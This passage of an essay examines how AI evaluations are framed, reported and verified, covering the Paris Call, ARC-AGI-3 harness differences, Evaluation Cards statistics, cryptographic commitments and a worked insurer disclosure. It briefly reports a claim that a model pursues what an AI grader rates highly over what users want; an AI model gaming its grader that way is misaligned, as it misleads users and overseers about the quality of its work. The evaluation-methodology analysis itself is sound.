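Somebody also has to decide what the test should reward. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that treating AI companies' evaluations as standards gives those companies authority they haven't earned.

A laboratory can test a toaster against a safety standard that experts, manufacturers and others have already agreed on. AI companies often publish a test before anyone has agreed what the product should do. Calling the test a standard makes it look as if that agreement exists and as if the company is an expert on whatever the test covers. Abdu and Jacobs point to OpenAI, which has described itself as creating "industry-wide standards to protect children". Protecting children involves moral and political questions that an AI company has no special qualification to answer.

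Abdu and Jacobs also criticise Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with testing cars and aircraft, and asked for money to develop it. They read this as a case for delaying regulation. His testimony may have had that effect, but his description of the science was fair, as the trouble with SWE-bench Verified later showed. The essay examines how companies and governments talk, but doesn't measure how often this talk changes a law or a purchase.

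The criticism also applies to legal research tools. The dispute over Thomson Reuters' error rate suggests that a tool's score can depend heavily on what counts as an error, and sellers shouldn't decide that alone. Following Abdu and Jacobs' proposed remedy, lawyers, judges and people who represent clients would first agree on a definition of an error, and the evaluator would then write a test to fit it.

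Abdu and Jacobs don't think this would remove the politics, because companies have distorted real standards too. Around the 1980s, small groups of firms began writing standards among themselves, which was faster because they left out most of the other people affected. A legal AI consortium could do the same if it consisted only of sellers and their largest customers. Wider agreement takes longer to reach, and AI products change within months. The evaluator can save time by seeking agreement on what counts as an error, which should stay the same for years, and updating the questions itself.

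### What governments ask for

Governments have recently shown much more interest in outside testing, but mainly to find out whether AI is dangerous. On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Under the text, the testing should also be consistent with existing practices, so a developer could argue that it already does enough. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

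The Dutch government's page lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories of the declaration, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six governments and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no effective means of enforcement.

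In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In the United States, however, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for the government to test advanced models, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. EU law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but the purpose is to find and reduce large-scale risks.

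The Paris Call emphasizes cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI. A model could pass every test for these dangers and still report the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided in a case. Safety testers also usually examine a model, not the finished product a law firm buys. The five-lawyer firm would learn almost nothing from the Paris Call's repository about which research tool to buy.

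Governments have more reason to support safety testing than quality testing, because a dangerous model can harm people who never chose to use it. Buyers of a poor research tool bear much of the harm themselves and have some reason to look for a better one. That argument is weaker for a tenant who relies on a free chatbot, or a customer whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim, because neither the tenant nor the customer chose the product after comparing it with others.

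Governments can also encourage tests of usefulness through what they buy. A court system, like a large law firm, could buy legal research tools only from vendors that enter them in a neutral comparison.

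## How to report a private evaluation so that outsiders can use it

A company can publish results from its own tests without waiting for a neutral evaluator. Thomson Reuters did so, but outsiders couldn't check the 90% it reported because it released neither the questions nor the grading rules. Truong and colleagues point out that private tests raise problems of trust. A fuller report can solve some of these problems without revealing the tests.

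### What a reader needs to know about a score

Suppose the insurer announces that 88% of its AI's draft letters passed. A reader needs to know what the letters were for and where the test cases came from, because a score on last year's disputes means more than a score on cases the team made up. The announcement should also give the exact model version and describe the harness.

The reader also needs to know who or what graded the letters, and how often experts who checked the grades disagreed with them. The grader's error rate on one model's work may not hold for another's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. If that is right, an insurer that switched to Astra would have to check its AI grader again.

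Luck and selection can also raise a score, so the report should give the number of attempts per case, how the company combined the results, a 95% interval, and how many versions of the system the team tried before it picked this one. It should also state who ran the test, who paid for it, and whether the model's supplier could have stopped publication.

Researchers have proposed several standard forms for this information. *EvalCards* (2025) groups it under reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. Developers who followed it would publish their prompts and report results from plain prompts separately from results that needed a special prompting method. Readers would then have noticed when Google compared a specially prompted Gemini score with GPT-4's.

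### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in one harness and 70.3% in another.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had explained the two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its write-up of tests on the previous version. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Both scores are correct, but readers need to know which harness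 produced a score before they can use it.

Comparing a standard-harness score with an adapter score can reverse a ranking. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8% in the standard harness. With its adapter, Argon scored 97.5%. A buyer who compared Argon's adapter score with Fable's standard score would put Argon 16 points ahead, although it is 31 points behind when both use the standard harness.

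The gap also depends on how much reasoning the tester lets the model do. At the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. Its best adapter score was 99.9%, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence based on that score. Comparing it with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gives a gain of 92 points, but the gain in the standard harness was about 55.

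OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in July, because it discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Keeping the reasoning and condensing the old messages raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI prefers the higher figure, but it uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so that figure is probably closer to what users of those products get. A company whose own software discards the reasoning may get a result closer to the lower figure. The insurer should therefore report whether its model has access to earlier letters in the same dispute, and what it retains from one letter to the next.

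### What Evaluation Cards record

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a public tool that collects AI test results from many sources and flags what is missing from each. It files every score under up to five levels: a family of related tests, a composite index of several tests, a single benchmark, a split (one part of that benchmark), and a metric (the scoring rule). For example, it files a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH under the MATH family, the Artificial Analysis index, the MATH-500 benchmark, the advanced split, and the accuracy metric.

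The levels would also help the insurer's readers. Its benchmark consists of disputed home claims, and its metric is the share of drafts that meet every mandatory line. If the insurer reported leaks as a separate split, readers would see that model A passed 92% of the leak cases and 87% of the others.

The tool then computes four signals. For reproducibility, it checks whether the report gives the temperature (a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary) and the maximum output length. For tests of agents, it also checks for details such as the test's plan and limits. If anything is missing, the tool flags the result and lists the gaps. For completeness, it calculates the share of 28 fields filled in the benchmark's record, with partial credit. The fields include the benchmark's purpose, scoring rules and known limitations.

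For provenance, the tool records whether the model's developer or someone else reported the score, along with any known risks of the benchmark. It computes the comparability signal only when there are at least two reports for the same model, benchmark and metric. If their scores differ by more than 5%, the tool flags them and lists the settings that differed. It gives no grades or pass marks. Readers can choose between a technical view and a plain-language view.

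Reuel and colleagues applied this to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic reproducibility fields. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers filled in none of the basic fields, while outsiders filled in 16.6% on average.

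For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party reported a score, so readers usually have nothing to check it against. Several organisations reported the same metric in 181 cases, and their results differed by more than 5% in 94 of these (51.9%). For example, three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

That 51.9% doesn't mean that half of all published scores are unreliable, because the 181 groups make up less than 0.4% of the combinations and aren't a random sample. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a test with 30 questions, scores that differ by only two questions exceed it. Some of the disagreements may also come from matching errors. In one of the examples, one organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reported 61.8% on the same benchmark, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may have tested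 different models.

Another headline figure, a median completeness of 10.7% (three fields out of 28), probably reflects the tool as much as the benchmarks. The tool takes most of its descriptions from automatically generated cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% for completeness and the rest 11%. A benchmark with excellent documentation could still score 11% because nobody had generated its card.

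The finding on reproducibility is harder to dismiss, but it matters less for a private suite, because outsiders who don't have the cases can't rerun the test even if they know the model's temperature setting. They need other evidence that the cases are sensible and honestly marked.

### Ways to share evidence without the tests

| Method | What outsiders see | What they can check | How a company could cheat |
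|---|---|---|---|
| Public sample, hidden remainder | A few real cases | Whether those cases and their grading make sense | Publish its best-looking cases |
| Separate redacted suite | Similar cases without private details | How any model does on them | Make them easier than the real ones |
| Outside auditor | The auditor's report | Whether the auditor confirms the score | Pick a lenient auditor or hand over tidied records |
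| Trusted party with secret tests and a secret model | The score | Little beyond the trusted party's word or the security of its system | Submit a model that customers never get |
| Cryptographic commitment | A code computed from the files | Whether the files have changed since | Commit to several suites and mention only the best |
| Suite pooled by one trade | Combined results, perhaps some cases | How products compare on shared work | Contribute cases its own system passes |

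ARC Prize publishes some of its games and keeps others hidden. The public ones were probably easier, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the benchmark. A company that publishes a sample of its cases can make the sample more convincing by letting an outsider draw it at random. *CapBencher* warns that the hidden cases become a less reliable test if developers keep submitting models and seeing their scores.

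Redacting a case requires more than changing the names. In the kitchen-floor case, the right answer depends on when the customer left home and how long the leak lasted, so a careless change of dates could make the refusal letter correct. An auditor could run the model on both the real and redacted cases and publish the two scores. If model A passed 88% of the real cases and 96% of the redacted ones, readers would know the redacted suite was too easy.

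An auditor who sees everything can check the most, but the insurer would have to protect its customers' privacy, and readers would have to trust an auditor whom the insurer pays.

Sometimes the model's owner and the test's owner don't trust each other. NIST avoids this problem in its face recognition tests by running the developers' software itself. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a method that relies more on cryptography. *Building trust in proprietary model benchmarks using cryptographically secure environments* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents it as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model, meaning that the developer can't see the questions and the tester can't see inside the model. The method doesn't fix a bad set of questions or stop a developer from submitting a special version of its model, as Meta did on Arena.

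### How a company can commit to its tests in advance

Almost any company can afford to make a cryptographic commitment. A program turns a file into a short code, called a hash. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. The insurer publishes the hash of its test suite before running the test. An auditor who later sees the suite can recompute the hash and confirm that the insurer hasn't removed the cases its model failed.

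*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed hashing the answers to tests on dangerous subjects such as bioterrorism. The organiser publishes the questions, but only hashes of the answers. Anyone can then hash a model's answer and see whether the codes match. This works best when a question has one exact answer that is hard to guess. If the answer is yes or no, anyone can hash both words and find out which is right, unless the organiser takes extra precautions. The method wouldn't work for the insurer's letters, because thousands of different letters could pass.

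If the insurer also commits to its results, an auditor can spot-check them. Suppose it publishes a separate hash for each of its 400 cases, covering the case, the draft and the verdict. To raise its score by five points, it would have to falsify 20 verdicts. An auditor who picked 40 cases at random and marked them again would have a nearly 90% chance of including at least one of the false verdicts. The auditor has to choose the cases after the insurer has committed, because otherwise the insurer could falsify only verdicts outside the sample.

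With a private benchmark, people have to trust the organiser to validate the problems, run the test, check the answers and report the scores. *P4Bench*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, aims to reduce the need for that trust. Its method for mathematics uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof could show that a program followed its marking rules. It would not answer the insurer's hardest question, which is whether those rules describe a good letter.

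### What competitors may pool

Firms in one trade could split the cost of writing test cases and learn from one another's failures. American property insurers have long pooled data on past claims, helped by a partial exemption from federal competition law dating from 1945. But in general, competitors in the United States and the European Union can break the law by exchanging information such as future prices, even through a trade association. The legal risk is lower when the results they share are old, averaged over many firms and handled by an outsider.

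A shared rubric could also reduce competition. If ten insurers agreed to refuse every claim for a leak that lasted more than 14 days, customers would gain nothing on such claims by choosing one insurer over another. A safer pool would test for mistakes that no insurer should make, such as misquoting a policy or disclosing another customer's details, and leave each insurer to decide when to pay. The group would still need legal advice, particularly before comparing what its members pay AI suppliers.

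### The insurer's one-page disclosure

Suppose the insurer has chosen model A and decides to publish this page:

> **AI drafts of replies to disputed home claims**
>
> A claims handler reads every draft and can change it before we send it. We tested the system from 9 to 13 November 2026 on 400 cases from the past two years, in roughly the same mix as the letters we now receive. We used model A, in the version its supplier released on 2 November, with version 31 of our instructions. We had tried 20 versions. The model could read the customer's latest letter, the claim file and the policy, and it wrote one draft per case. Of the 400 drafts, 352 (88%) met all our essential requirements, with a 95% interval of 85% to 91%. On the 100 cases we kept from the team that writes the instructions, 85% did. Fourteen of the 400 drafts wrongly refused a claim, and none disclosed another customer's details.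 A program checked two requirements and an AI model checked four. Without seeing those verdicts, handlers marked 60 drafts as good and 60 as bad. The automatic checks had passed 18 of the bad drafts and failed one of the good ones. A second handler reread 500 letters, drawn at random from those we sent in October, and found that four wrongly refused a claim. The project team ran the test, internal audit checked it, and we paid for it. Model A's supplier had no say in what we published. We keep back the cases, the wording of our requirements, our results for other models and the price we pay. We gave the regulator a hash of the cases and requirements on 6 November, and hashes of the results on 13 November.

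A careful reader can learn something from this page that the insurer didn't spell out. The automatic checks passed 30% of the bad drafts and failed about 2% of the good ones. Correcting the score for those errors gives:

(0.88 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.017) ≈ 0.85

So about 85% of the drafts were probably good. The true number of wrongful refusals in the test was closer to 20 than 14 if the checks missed them at the same rate as other failures.

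The most useful figure for customers is the four wrongful refusals in 500 letters, because it describes what people received after a handler had read the draft. At that rate, about 160 of the insurer's 20,000 letters a year would be wrongful refusals. Because the sample is small, the number could be anywhere from about 60 to 400.

| Claim | Regulator | Customer | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% of the test drafts passed | Yes, by marking a sample again | No | No |
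| The interval is 85% to 91% | Yes, by arithmetic | Yes, by arithmetic | Yes, by arithmetic |
| The insurer fixed the cases before the test | Yes, from the hash | No | No |
| Four of 500 letters wrongly refused a claim | Yes, by rereading them | Only for their own letter | No |
| Model A can do this kind of work | Yes, from the drafts | No | Roughly, by testing it on its own cases |

If the regulator has the power to demand the files, it can check nearly everything, but it can't tell from the hash whether the insurer ran the test privately several times before 6 November. Customers depend on the regulator to check and publish what it finds, because they can check very little themselves.

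A rival learns that model A is worth testing, which might save it a few hundred dollars. It doesn't learn which cases the insurer found expensive or how the insurer handles leaks in empty houses. The insurer has less reason to keep its rule about those leaks from customers. A customer who knew the rule could send photographs with the first letter and avoid a wrongful refusal. A dishonest customer could fake the photographs, but the insurer already has to watch for fakes.

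An insurer whose drafts passed only 60% of the time would probably publish nothing. A regulator could therefore require the same page every year from every insurer that uses AI for these letters. The pass rates wouldn't be comparable, since each insurer would have its own cases and requirements. But if the regulator defined a wrongful refusal and selected the 500 letters itself, customers could compare insurers on wrongful refusals without anyone publishing test cases.
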